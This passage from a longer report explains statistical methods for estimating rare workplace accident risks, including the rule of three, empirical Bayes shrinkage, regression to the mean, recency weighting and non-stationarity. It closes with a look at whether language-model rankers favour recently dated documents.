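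More records won't correct a probability estimate if the same share of accidents goes unreported. With 10,000 knife accidents, the file would contain about 2,100, and a planner who assumed it was complete would still estimate a rate almost five times too low, but with more confidence. An accurate estimate requires either a representative set of records or a known reporting rate for each kind of accident, which the Michigan hospitals made it possible to calculate for knives and forklifts.

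Selection can still leave hazards off a list if the search returns only a few results. Five forklift reports may fill the screen while the only knife report ranks sixth. Software could reduce this problem by grouping reports of the same hazard and showing the planner one from each group.

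## How can one estimate the chance of an accident that has rarely or never happened?

A small water utility has logged 400 valve-pit entries without an incident. Suppose the log is complete. Dividing zero incidents by 400 entries gives a risk of zero, which can't be right, because workers have died in other valve pits. We can't learn much about a rare event from a record this short.

### What 400 uneventful jobs rule out

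A clean record does rule out high rates. If each entry has a chance p of an incident, and one entry doesn't affect the next, the chance of n entries in a row without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 per cent, the utility would have had only a 1.8 per cent chance of 400 clean entries. At 0.1 per cent, it would have had a 67 per cent chance. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would turn up 5 per cent of the time:

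(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 400 entries it gives 3/400, or 0.75 per cent, so a log of that length without an incident is compatible with any rate up to one incident in 133 entries. The utility would need 3,000 entries without an incident to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

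*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of operations. The rule also applies to periods of time without an accident. *Using Advanced Analytics to Predict and Prevent Workplace Injuries* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) repeats reports that, on the day in 2010 when a blast killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, executives were aboard to celebrate seven years without a serious accident. Seven such years rule out only rates above 3/7 a year, or roughly one serious accident every 28 months.

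The upper limit is a poor estimate of the chance of an accident. Suppose the utility has also used a new hoist 40 times without trouble. The limits are 0.75 per cent for the pits and 7.5 per cent for the hoist, so a manager who treats them as estimates will send the safety officer to the hoist only because crews have used it less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in this way when used in later calculations or decisions. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information instead.

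### Which jobs are similar enough?

Most of that information comes from other people's jobs, and someone has to decide which ones to count. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Reference class | Jobs | Incidents | Rates compatible with the record, per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's pits beside sewers | 40 | 0 | 0 to 75 |
| All the utility's valve pits | 400 | 0 | 0 to 7.5 |
| All confined spaces in the region | 50,000 | 50 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

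The last row gives a precise estimate, but it includes grain silos and ships' tanks, so it is too broad to describe tomorrow's job well. The first row describes that job well but contains almost no information. This is the reference class problem. More data doesn't solve it, because a planner with more records can always look for a closer match until few records remain.

In *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (1990), the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer illustrates the problem with a driver called Mr Smith. Drivers in Ontario averaged 0.0606 accidents each in 1984. Smith is 22, and drivers of that age averaged 0.0840. Men of that age averaged 0.1152, so the estimate for Smith nearly doubles once his age and sex are taken into account. Married men tend to have fewer accidents, but Ontario didn't record marital status. If we learned that Smith was married, we would know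 that 0.1152 was the wrong figure but not what the right one was. Hauer concludes that judgement is unavoidable here and that "one should not pretend otherwise".

Retrieval software also has this judgement built in, usually where users can't see it. HARNESS discards any record whose similarity to the search is below 0.5. If someone calculated a rate from the remaining records, that cut-off would define the reference class, although its designers chose it to find relevant reading rather than to estimate risk.

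A statistical model can help when too few past cases closely match the one in question. The United States had more than 200,000 railway level crossings, but Hauer couldn't find enough that matched a particular one on every feature. So he used the whole set to fit an equation that predicts accidents from road traffic, trains per day and type of warning sign. The equation gives an expected rate for a crossing with exactly 550 cars and two trains a day, even if no other crossing has those numbers. A similar equation could estimate the risk of entering a valve pit from its depth, its distance from a sewer and the time since the last entry, provided that someone recorded these for uneventful entries as well.

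### Combining a narrow class with a broad one

The usual compromise is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate from a small group towards the rate of a larger one. The most common version assumes that each utility has its own true incident rate, λ, and that these rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. Before looking at this utility's log, the relative plausibility of each λ is

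λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

where a and b describe the broad class. The number of incidents in n jobs follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of seeing x incidents is then proportional to

λ^x × e^(−nλ)

Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n in place of b. Its mean is the new estimate:

estimated rate = (a + x) / (b + n)

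In effect, the broad class contributes a incidents in b jobs, and the utility adds its own. If the broad rate is 1 per 1,000 and carries the weight of 1,000 jobs, then a = 1 and b = 1,000. With no incidents in 400 entries, the estimate is

(1 + 0) / (1,000 + 400) = 0.71 per 1,000

The clean record has lowered the estimate by a little over a quarter. The upper 95 per cent limit is now 3/1,400, or 2.1 per 1,000, compared with 7.5 from the utility's log alone.

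The weight b shouldn't be a guess. It equals the average rate in the broad class divided by the variance of the true rates, so it depends on how much utilities differ. If their rates average 1 per 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1 per 1,000, b is 0.001/0.001², or 1,000. The more alike they are, the more the broad rate should count:

| Standard deviation between utilities, per 1,000 | Weight in jobs | Estimate after 0 incidents in 400 | Estimate after 2 incidents in 400 |
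|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 100 | 0.20 | 4.20 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.14 |
| 0.32 | 10,000 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Utility's own record only | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

Someone who would rather not rely on other utilities might choose a prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data) that is meant to be neutral, but they would still have to choose between neutral priors that give different estimates. After 400 clean entries, treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely gives an estimate of 2.5 per 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral prior, gives 1.2 per 1,000.

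### Road safety already works this way

Hauer's method, known as empirical Bayes because the data on similar sites supply the prior, does the same calculation in a different notation:

estimate = w × average for similar sites + (1 − w) × the site's own count

w = average / (average + variance)

One of Hauer's examples is an urban level crossing that had two accidents in five years. Similar crossings averaged 0.1195 accidents over five years, with a variance of 0.0275, so w is 0.81 and the estimate is 0.81 × 0.1195 + 0.19 × 2, or 0.48. This is a quarter of the crossing's own count and four times the average for similar crossings. He calculates a standard deviation of 0.30 for this estimate, compared with 1.4 for an estimate based on the crossing's count alone.

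According to *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), the method is part of the US Highway Safety Manual, and state road agencies routinely use it to choose which roads to fix. When MoDOT, Missouri's road agency, teaches the method, it describes much the same trade-off as the table of reference classes. Similar sites provide a larger sample but may differ from the site being assessed in ways the data don't capture.

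*Beyond Empirical Bayes* extends the method to Ohio's road inventory, with 408,304 road segments and 2.9 million crashes. On roads with little traffic, crash rates calculated from each segment's own record varied widely, mostly because of noise. This spread narrowed by a factor of 4 to 23 as traffic increased. The shrunk estimates were much more stable at all traffic levels. Letting each class of road have its own rate, while pulling the rates towards a common average, also predicted crashes better than treating all classes alike.

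In Ohio, doubling the traffic on a road was associated with only 40 to 62 per cent more crashes, depending on the class of road. If the same is true of pit work, a utility that doubles its entries should expect less than twice as many incidents, perhaps because its crews get more practice. This complicates every rate in this section, since applying a busy utility's rate per entry to one that rarely opens a pit would then underestimate the second utility's risk.

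### After a bad year

Shrinkage also helps predict what will follow an unusually bad year. Hauer lists one year's accidents at about 10,000 similar level crossings, of which 160 had one accident, eight had two, one had three and the rest had none. Suppose the railway then installs flashing lights at the eight crossings that had two accidents each. Hauer's formula gives an expected 0.2 accidents per crossing in this group the following year, so their total would be expected to fall from 16 to fewer than two even if the lights had no effect.

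This is regression to the mean. The eight crossings really were more dangerous, at about 11 times the average rate, so it made sense to start there. But most of them were also unlucky that year, and bad luck usually doesn't recur. A report for the Federal Highway Administration calls the resulting bias one of the most serious problems in accident analysis, and says it arises because agencies don't choose sites at random.

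Companies are probably also more likely to buy hazard-forecasting software when they have just had several injuries, and their injuries would probably fall the next year without it. The Occupational Health & Safety article, written by the general manager of a company that sells such software, describes a manufacturer whose incident rate fell by 76 per cent and an energy company whose rate fell by 67 per cent. It doesn't compare them with similar firms that didn't buy the software, so regression to the mean could explain some or all of the improvement.

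### How much of a firm's injury rate is luck?

American companies usually measure safety by their total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A recordable injury is roughly one that needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. Because 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, a TRIR of 1 means about one worker in 100 has such an injury each year.

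In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction organisations. They attribute 96 to 98 per cent of the changes in the recordable injury rate (TRIR) to random variation, and found that a company needs at least 100 months of data before its past rate predicts its future rate reasonably well. They tested predictions from past injury rates only, so a model that also used information about planned work might do better.

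A firm with 100 workers and a true rate of exactly 1 recordable injury per 200,000 hours has a 37 per cent chance of no recordable injuries in a year and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. A manager may therefore win an award one year and have to explain a doubled injury rate the next without having changed anything. If the firm has one injury in 200,000 hours, the 95 per cent interval for its true rate is 0.18 to 5.66. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a firm would need about 300 million hours of work to justify quoting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place.

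They also compare two invented companies. One has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. A client choosing a contractor would probably prefer the second, but the intervals overlap (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19), so the records don't show that it is safer. Shrinkage would also help here, by moving the smaller company's rate further towards the industry average than the larger one's.

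### What 97 per cent accuracy can mean

Rare events also make it hard to judge a forecasting system. Take a system that flags 90 per cent of the jobs that will have an incident (its sensitivity, which is the same as recall) and correctly clears 95 per cent of those that won't (its specificity). These would be excellent figures for a hazard forecast. If one job in 1,000 has an incident, 100,000 jobs would turn out like this:

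| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Cleared | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, are correct. The system's predictions are correct for 95.0 per cent of jobs, but predicting "no incident" for every job would be correct for 99.9 per cent. The system would need a specificity of about 99.91 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity.

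The system is still useful. A flagged job is about 18 times as likely as an average one to have an incident. A supervisor could spend ten extra minutes on each flagged job, since only one job in 20 is flagged, but stopping work on all of them would be harder to justify. The value of the alarms depends on how much time and work is lost in responding to them, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Predictive Solutions, the company behind the Occupational Health & Safety article, has nevertheless advertised accuracy. In 2012 its general manager wrote that a group from Carnegie Mellon University had studied four years of safety data and built models that predict the number of injuries at a work site with 80 to 97 per cent accuracy. By 2016, ISHN's *New White Paper reveals how predictive analytics is saving lives at work* reported that customers could "predict with accuracy rates as high as 97%". ENR's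 *Can Big Safety Data Collection Help Prevent Future Jobsite Injuries?* described the claim as predicting workplace injuries with up to 97 per cent accuracy. None of the three gives the share of sites that had injuries, the number of injuries the models missed or the number of false alarms.

Without those figures, 97 per cent could describe a very good model or a useless one. At a site with 20 workers and a recordable rate of 2, the average among the firms that Bayona and colleagues studied, people work about 3,300 hours a month in total, and the expected number of injuries is 0.033. Someone who predicts "none" every month will be right about 97 per cent of the time. The Carnegie Mellon models may have done far better, for example if they were tested on large sites with many injuries, but the published claim doesn't show it.

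ENR also reports the company's claim that a large contractor had no lost-time injuries at 90 per cent of its sites after using predictive analytics. If there were one such injury per 200,000 hours worked, about 90 per cent of sites with ten workers would have none in a year even without the analytics.

### Do near misses predict deaths?

A company that has had no deaths may have had hundreds of near misses and minor injuries. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents, proposed that there were 300 incidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Safety managers took this "safety triangle" to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. Critics say that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes, and nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his data are lost.

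Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted each mine's less serious events in one year and checked whether anyone died there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The figures below are odds ratios, so 1.10 means that each additional event was associated with 10 per cent higher odds of a death the following year.

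| Additional event in the previous year | Unadjusted | Adjusted for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The first column mostly reflects size, because a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind, so it supports Heinrich less strongly than it appears to. After adjustment, the two middle rows can no longer be distinguished from no effect. Disabling injuries still predict deaths, and so do events without injury, though each of those events adds very little.

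Total days lost predicted deaths better. After adjusting for hours worked, Yorio and Moore found that mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the following year, compared with mines that had none. But they chose the groupings by trying several on the same data, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is.

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) estimates from the unadjusted figures that about 83 near misses raise the chance of a death as much as one disabling injury. Odds ratios multiply, so the number should be about 25 (at 1.08 per near miss, 1.08²⁵ is roughly 6.8, the odds ratio for one disabling injury). The adjusted figures give about 16.

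The breakdown by cause is more useful to a planner. Roof falls made up 73 per cent of the near misses but only 9 per cent of the deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29 per cent of the deaths but only 0.4 per cent of the near misses. The regulator requires mines to report unplanned roof falls even when nobody is hurt, but has no such general rule for trucks that nearly hit someone. A system that learned about hazards from these near misses would mostly warn about roof falls.

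Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths at their ten organisations. This seems to contradict the mining study, but ordinary injuries predicted little in the mines too, once size was taken into account. Ten organisations may also have too few deaths to reveal a weak link. An event's value for predicting deaths seems to depend on whether it could easily have killed someone, which is true of a roof fall in an empty tunnel but not of a cut finger. This fits the Construction Industry Institute's finding that high-energy near misses and deaths have similar warning signs.

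Near misses of this kind make it possible to estimate the chance of an accident that a company has never had, by splitting it into steps:

P(collapse from bad air) = P(gas alarm) × P(collapse, given an alarm)

If the utility's 400 clean entries included eight gas alarms, the first term, the chance of an alarm on each entry, is 2 per cent. If records from many utilities show that one alarm in 50 ends with a worker collapsing, the result is 0.4 collapses per 1,000 entries. The utility needs other utilities' records only for the second figure. That figure is less reliable because crews are much less likely to report an alarm than a collapse, so the records overstate how often alarms lead to collapses. The calculation also leaves out collapses that happen without an alarm, such as when a crew forgets the gas meter.

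Working conditions can give an even earlier signal. Bayona and colleagues found that each additional percentage point in the share of high-energy hazards with a direct control was associated with about 3 per cent fewer serious injuries and deaths. But the follow-up lasted only four months, and the organisations had 106 such injuries in the whole 22-month study, so the estimate probably depends on a few dozen injuries at most. In the same data, organisations with better pre-job briefs had serious injuries more often. Bayona and colleagues suggest that these organisations may report injuries more fully, which is possible, but the result is also a reason to be cautious about the 3 per cent estimate.

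### When one accident outweighs the rest

All the estimates so far count accidents without regard to their severity. This is a serious omission where severity has a heavy tail, meaning that the largest events are so much worse than typical ones that they cause a substantial share of the total harm. Of the 772 deaths at the mines in the study, 29 came from a single disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether each mine had any deaths in a year, so that this disaster wouldn't dominate their results. That was sensible for their question, but a planner estimating expected deaths would also need the number of deaths.

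Suppose that at a chemical plant one job in 10,000 kills one worker, and one in 200,000 causes an explosion that kills 30. Over 200,000 jobs, the plant should expect 20 deaths from the first kind of accident and 30 from the second. But a record of 20,000 jobs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no explosion, and an average taken from a record without one would miss more than half of the expected deaths. Applying statistical shrinkage to the accident rate doesn't correct this. The planner needs a separate estimate of how bad an accident could be, based on the amount of energy or toxic material present.

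### How large would a trial have to be?

The most convincing test of a forecasting system would be a randomised trial, in which crews do some jobs with its forecasts and others without, and researchers compare the accidents. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

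jobs, where p₁ and p₂ are the incident rates without and with the system. If the system halves the rate from 1 per 1,000 to 0.5 per 1,000, this gives

n = 7.85 × 0.0014988 / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

The trial would need about 94,000 jobs in all, with 47 incidents expected in one arm and 23 or 24 in the other. Halving incidents would also be a very large effect for a hazard list. If the system prevented a fifth of them, the trial would need about 706,000 jobs.

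To detect a halving in the rate of any rare event, a trial needs about 47 events in the arm without the system. The 31 organisations in the study by Bayona and colleagues worked 361 million hours in 22 months and had four deaths. At that rate, a trial to show that a system halves deaths would take all 31 organisations about 43 years, and the software would no longer be in use by the end.

A trial could instead measure how many high-energy hazards have direct controls. On average, the organisations had them on 54 per cent of these hazards. To detect a rise to 64 per cent, researchers would need to check about 380 hazards in each arm if hazards were independent. They would have to randomise whole crews, since workers who see a forecast for one job will remember it on the next. Hazards handled by the same crew tend to be alike, so the trial would need a larger sample. With ten hazards per crew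 and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many hazards, or about 72 crews in each arm. A large contractor could run that in a season. If Bayona and colleagues' figure of 3 per cent fewer serious injuries and deaths per percentage point were causal, a ten-point rise would prevent about a quarter of them, but the trial itself would show only that crews had put more controls in place.

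## How fast do old incidents lose their value, and how much should recent ones count?

Analysts tend to use long records to study rare accidents, because thirty years of pit entries contain more incidents than three. But a long record also covers work that crews no longer do in the same way. The HARNESS search, as Das and colleagues describe it, ignores the dates of records that go back to 1990. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the planner wants to learn, because an old report can explain very well how an accident happens even if it is a poor guide to how often it happens.

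### Four kinds of change

Change over time in how often events happen, or in what causes them, is called non-stationarity. Workplace records have at least four sources of it:

| What changes | Effect on a rate from old records | Effect on an old account of how the harm happened |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and methods | Too high or too low | Obsolete if the equipment has gone, otherwise sound |
| Rules and controls | Usually too high | Sound, and it explains why the control exists |
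| Mix of work | Wrong for all jobs together, perhaps right for each type | Sound |
| Reporting and coding | Moves even if the danger hasn't | Sound, but perhaps harder to find |

Suppose a 1992 report describes a worker who suffocated after climbing into a tank that another crew had flushed with nitrogen. Nitrogen has no smell and displaces oxygen, so the same hazard could still kill someone. But the report is nearly useless for estimating how often tank entries end in death today, because OSHA's main rule on confined spaces took effect in 1993 and many crews now carry gas meters.

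A change in the mix of work can change the overall injury rate without making any job more dangerous. The contractor in the earlier example had 1.2 injuries per 1,000 hand-tool jobs and 10 per 1,000 crane jobs. If crane jobs rise from 2 to 20 per cent of its work, its overall rate rises from 1.4 to 3.0 per 1,000. Keeping a separate rate for each type of job avoids this problem.

Changes in coding are easier to miss. The US system for classifying injuries changed in 2023, in the middle of the data that Smetana and colleagues used to train their networks. They kept the older version because most of their records predate the change. That is sensible for now, but every new record has to fit the old categories. An analyst who counts injuries by code across 2023 also has to check that a sudden rise isn't just the result of a new definition. Changes can also hide each other. If the true injury rate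 halves while the share of injuries that employers report doubles, the recorded rate stays flat.

### What it costs to ignore change

Suppose pit work has become steadily safer, so that the incident rate halves every ten years, and crews do the same amount of work each year. If the rate today is r, the rate t years ago was r × 2^(t/10), which makes it 8r thirty years ago. The average over the whole period is

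average = (r/30) × ∫₀³⁰ 2^(t/10) dt

= (r/30) × (10/ln 2) × (2³ − 1) ≈ 3.4r

A utility that counts all thirty years equally would therefore estimate the risk at 3.4 times its current level. This errs on the side of caution for the pits, but it could draw the safety officer's attention away from other work where the rate hasn't fallen. The error is more dangerous if the rate instead doubles every ten years, because the same average would then be only 0.42r, less than half the current risk.

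### What it costs to overcorrect

The usual remedy is recency weighting, which counts recent records more heavily than old ones. In the exponential version, a record that is t years old gets a weight of

weight = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of five years, an incident from today counts as 1, one from five years ago as a half, and one from twenty years ago as a sixteenth. The weights of all the years, however far back the record goes, add up to

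∫₀^∞ 2^(−t/5) dt = 5/ln 2 ≈ 7.2 years

Suppose a type of serious accident happens on average once in 20 years, at a constant rate, and the record contains only one. The day after that accident, the weighted estimate is 1/7.2 per year, or one accident every seven years. After twenty years without another, the accident counts for only 1/16 as much, and the estimate drops to (1/16)/7.2, or one every 115 years, although the true rate is still one in 20.

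A window is simpler, because it counts the last few years equally and ignores the rest. It has a cliff edge, though, since an accident can count fully on Monday and not at all on Tuesday. This table compares both methods on a thirty-year record:

| Method | Estimate if the rate halves every ten years (true value 1.0) | Years of evidence, judged by random error |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 years equally | 3.4 | 30 |
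| Half-life of 10 years | 2.4 | 22 |
| Half-life of 5 years | 1.8 | 14 |
| Last 10 years only | 1.4 | 10 |
| Last 5 years only | 1.2 | 5 |

The last column gives the length of the equally weighted record that would have the same random error if the rate were constant. For a five-year half-life, this length is about twice the total weight because many older years still contribute a little, which reduces the random error. Weighting the last 14 years equally and ignoring earlier ones would do about as well on both measures, with an estimate of 1.7, so how far back the record effectively reaches matters more than whether the weights decline gradually or stop at a cutoff.

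No single length suits every hazard. For a window of w years, let m be the average rate in the window divided by the current rate, and let r be the number of incidents a year at the current rate. The expected squared error, as a fraction of the true rate squared, is

error² = (m − 1)² + m/(r × w)

The left-hand term is the error from using old data, and the right-hand term is the error from having too little data. With ten incidents a year and a rate that halves every decade, the total error is smallest for a window of about three years. For an accident that now happens once in 20 years, the best window is about 13 years, and even then the typical error is 1.7 times the rate. A system that applies one half-life to a whole database will therefore be wrong for either its common hazards or its rare ones. No window is good enough for the rare ones, so the utility also needs other utilities' records.

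### When something changed on a known date

Incident rates often change abruptly, for example when a utility buys ventilation fans. An analyst can then compare the records from before and after the change. Suppose the utility had 12 incidents in 4,000 pit entries before it bought the fans and 3 in 4,000 afterwards. If the rate had not changed, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to happen in either period, and the chance of three or fewer happening in the later one would be 1.8 per cent, so the utility could reasonably stop using the old rate.

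When accidents are rare, this test almost never detects a change. Four accidents before the fans and none after would happen 6 per cent of the time even if the fans had no effect, so passing the usual 5 per cent threshold requires at least five before and none after. A utility with only two deaths on record can't use deaths to learn whether the fans worked.

The test is also too lenient if the analyst searches for the date with the biggest contrast, because a long enough record will contain a large contrast by chance. Change-point tests account for that search. In *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, Berton and Rahmani (2025) applied one such test, the Pettitt test, to US flood records and split each record at the shift it found. This improved estimates of moderate floods, though the gains varied by region and type of site.

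### The argument over whether stationarity is dead

Flood engineers have also long argued about how much to rely on old records, though they have much better data. A dam has to withstand floods for decades, so its designers must decide whether the past century of river flows is still a good guide to future ones. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) wrote that engineers throughout the developed world had assumed stationarity, the idea that nature varies "within an unchanging envelope". They argued that climate change had made this assumption untenable.

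Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that a model with changing rates isn't automatically better. It has extra parameters, such as the slope of a trend, that must also be estimated from the data. If the trend is real and the model describes it correctly, the estimates become less biased but more variable. They would allow a changing model only when someone can explain the change and predict its course, for example from records of how much of a river basin has been built over. Otherwise, they recommend a constant model that doesn't understate the uncertainty.

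In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015), Milly and colleagues accept that extra parameters add uncertainty and that every model needs some constant part, and they say the dispute is partly about wording. But they point out that when a record is short or erratic, a test can easily miss a real trend. Physics gives good reason to expect the water cycle to change, so they would use that knowledge alongside the flow records, which may not reveal the change until long after a dam is built.

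*Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* put the question to a test. It took 1,250 records of the largest flow in each year at US sites, fitted models to the first half of each record and checked them against the second half. It compared three methods:

- a constant model, which treats all the early years alike
- an extrapolated model, which fits a trend and continues it
- an updated constant model, which fits a trend and then holds the rate at its final value

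The constant model performed best overall, and extrapolation was rarely the best. But where physical changes in the river basin had affected the early flows, the updated constant model did much better than the other two.

This favours Montanari and Koutsoyiannis when data are scarce and nobody can explain a trend. It doesn't refute Milly and colleagues, who are concerned about a climate effect that is still growing and may have been small in the years tested. It also doesn't support averaging all the data when the cause of a change is known.

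Workplaces resemble the altered river basins more than the untouched ones, because employers usually know when they made a change such as buying the fans. If the pit rate has halved every ten years, the updated constant model forecasts r, the current rate, for the next decade. The true average will be 0.72r if the decline continues and r if it stops, so the forecast is tolerable in both cases, while the thirty-year average of 3.4r is far off. The method can mislead when an apparent decline was only luck, so the analyst should be able to name a cause for the decline before using it.

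Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, suggest adapting past observations to represent future conditions, which would let the utility keep its old data. If tests elsewhere show that fans prevent three-quarters of bad-air incidents, the utility can count its 12 old incidents as 3. Adding the 3 recent ones gives 6 in 8,000 entries, the same rate as in the recent years alone but based on twice as many entries. The three-quarters figure has to come from somewhere else, because taking it from the utility's own drop from 12 to 3 would use the same incidents twice and only appear to add evidence.

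### People react to the last disaster and then forget it

Planners give recent events more weight even without a formula. One likely reason is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured the effect in US flood insurance, where homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy. The government sets prices nationally, so a flood doesn't raise the price of a policy in the town it hits.

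After a large flood, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by up to 9 per cent in the affected communities, then declined steadily. After nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have changed their estimates very little. Gallagher compared the pattern with a formula that discounts old evidence:

estimate = (α + Σ y × δ^age) / (α + β + Σ δ^age)

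Here y is 1 for a year with a flood and 0 for a year without, age is the number of years since then, and α and β describe what people believed at the start. This is the shrinkage formula from the previous section, changed so that older years can count for less. If δ is 1, people give every year in the record equal weight. If δ is 0.87, each year's evidence loses half its weight every five years. The versions that fitted the insurance data best always had δ below 1.

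Turnover, as well as forgetting, could explain why old floods lose their influence. On average, 5.5 per cent of residents moved each year, and newcomers may know nothing about floods that happened before they arrived. When Gallagher assumed that people used only the years they had lived in a county, equal weighting of those years could also fit the data in many versions of the model. A work crew with high turnover could likewise lose knowledge of past incidents even if no one forgot them. In one laboratory game about flood insurance, subjects did weigh the past evenly.

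The jump in policies after a flood may not be the mistake, either. Many economists think too few Americans have flood insurance, so the number of policies may be closest to right in the year after a flood. The calculation also assumes that each community's chance of a flood stayed constant from 1958 to 2007, which is close to the assumption that Milly and colleagues reject. If floods were becoming more common, giving the latest one some extra weight would be reasonable, but letting that weight fade would be harder to defend.

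The relevance of a flood seems to have affected people's insurance decisions less than it should have. People in communities that had no flood but shared a television market with one that did increased their insurance by about a third as much as people in flooded communities. The increase was the same whether or not the flooded area included the county whose flood history was most like their own. If a safety manager circulates news of an accident at another site, crews might similarly take precautions against an accident that couldn't happen to them.

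Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found a more encouraging pattern after a single large storm. The increase in insurance vanished within three years inside the official flood zone, but it lasted just outside, where the storm revealed a substantial risk that the zone's boundary didn't reflect. A plausible explanation is that people outside the zone learned of a new risk, while those inside were only reminded of one they already knew about. For a planner, an accident that reveals an unknown hazard deserves a permanent place on the list, even if a single accident should barely change the estimated rate of a familiar hazard.

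### Do language models rank newer documents higher?

A search system could favor recent documents even if nobody designed it to. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven language models from 2023 and 2024. Each model sorted 100 passages by relevance to a question. The researchers then added invented publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the model sort the list again.

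In a second test, they showed four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then added the date 1980 to the passage the model had preferred and 2025 to the other, and counted how often the model switched its preference.

| Model | Top ten became newer by (years, two sets of questions) | Preferences that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 and 4.8 | 25% |
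| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 and 2.2 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 and 2.8 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 and 1.5 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 and 3.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 and 1.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 and 1.4 | Not tested |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the dates. Because the oldest dates were at the top of the list, even random reshuffling would make the top ten newer. Fang and colleagues describe no control in which every passage had the same date, so the top-ten figures combine a preference for new documents with ranking changes that would have happened anyway. Similarly, in the test of pairs, adding almost any text to two equally good passages might change which one is preferred. Repeating that test with the newer date on the originally preferred passage would separate the two causes.

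The larger models were generally steadier, and current ones may be steadier still. But HARNESS relies on GPT-4o, so the question matters in practice to its users. Karkar and Chopra found a related recency bias in forecasts but didn't measure how often it occurred. A safety department can check its system by running the same search twice, once with the real dates and once with the dates shuffled among the records. If the order of the results changes much, the software should hide the dates while it ranks the records and show them to the planner afterwards.

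### Train on the past, test on the future

Forecasting later years from earlier ones shows how much old records are worth. Researchers more often split their records at random, which can hide the old records' loss of value. Suppose the incident rate in pits fell from 8 to 1 per 1,000 entries over thirty years, and a model forecasts the long-run average of 3.4 per 1,000 for every entry. A random tenth of the entries will also average about 3.4, so the model will look well calibrated. But its forecast will be far too high for the following year, when the rate will be just under 1.

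The hazard studies mostly don't test how fast old incidents lose their value. Baker and colleagues held back 10 per cent of their reports, which ran from the early 2000s to 2018, for testing, but don't mention splitting them by date. Smetana and colleagues split 102,922 reports from 2015 to 2025 into three parts, also without mentioning date order. Das and colleagues don't say whether they limited the HARNESS search to records older than each test plan. Engineers at Meta who forecast risky code changes did test their models on later changes, so testing on later data is practical where records are plentiful.

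Splitting the training and test data by date would probably matter less for Baker and colleagues' task than for forecasting accident rates. They predicted the kind of harm given an accident, and grinding still throws particles into eyes as it did in 2003. But a random split can put one report in the training set and another from the same site and month in the test set, and their shared wording could help the model.

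A rolling test is better than a single split by date, which gives only one test, on later years that might include a recession or a pandemic. The analyst forecasts 2016 from the records up to 2015, then 2017 from the records up to 2016, and so on. Repeating this with several half-lives shows which one would have worked best. The analyst should leave the last few years out of this comparison and use them for a final check, because the best half-life may have scored well by luck. For rare accidents, all the half-lives will score about the same, so the test won't show which is best.

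### One rule for lists and another for rates

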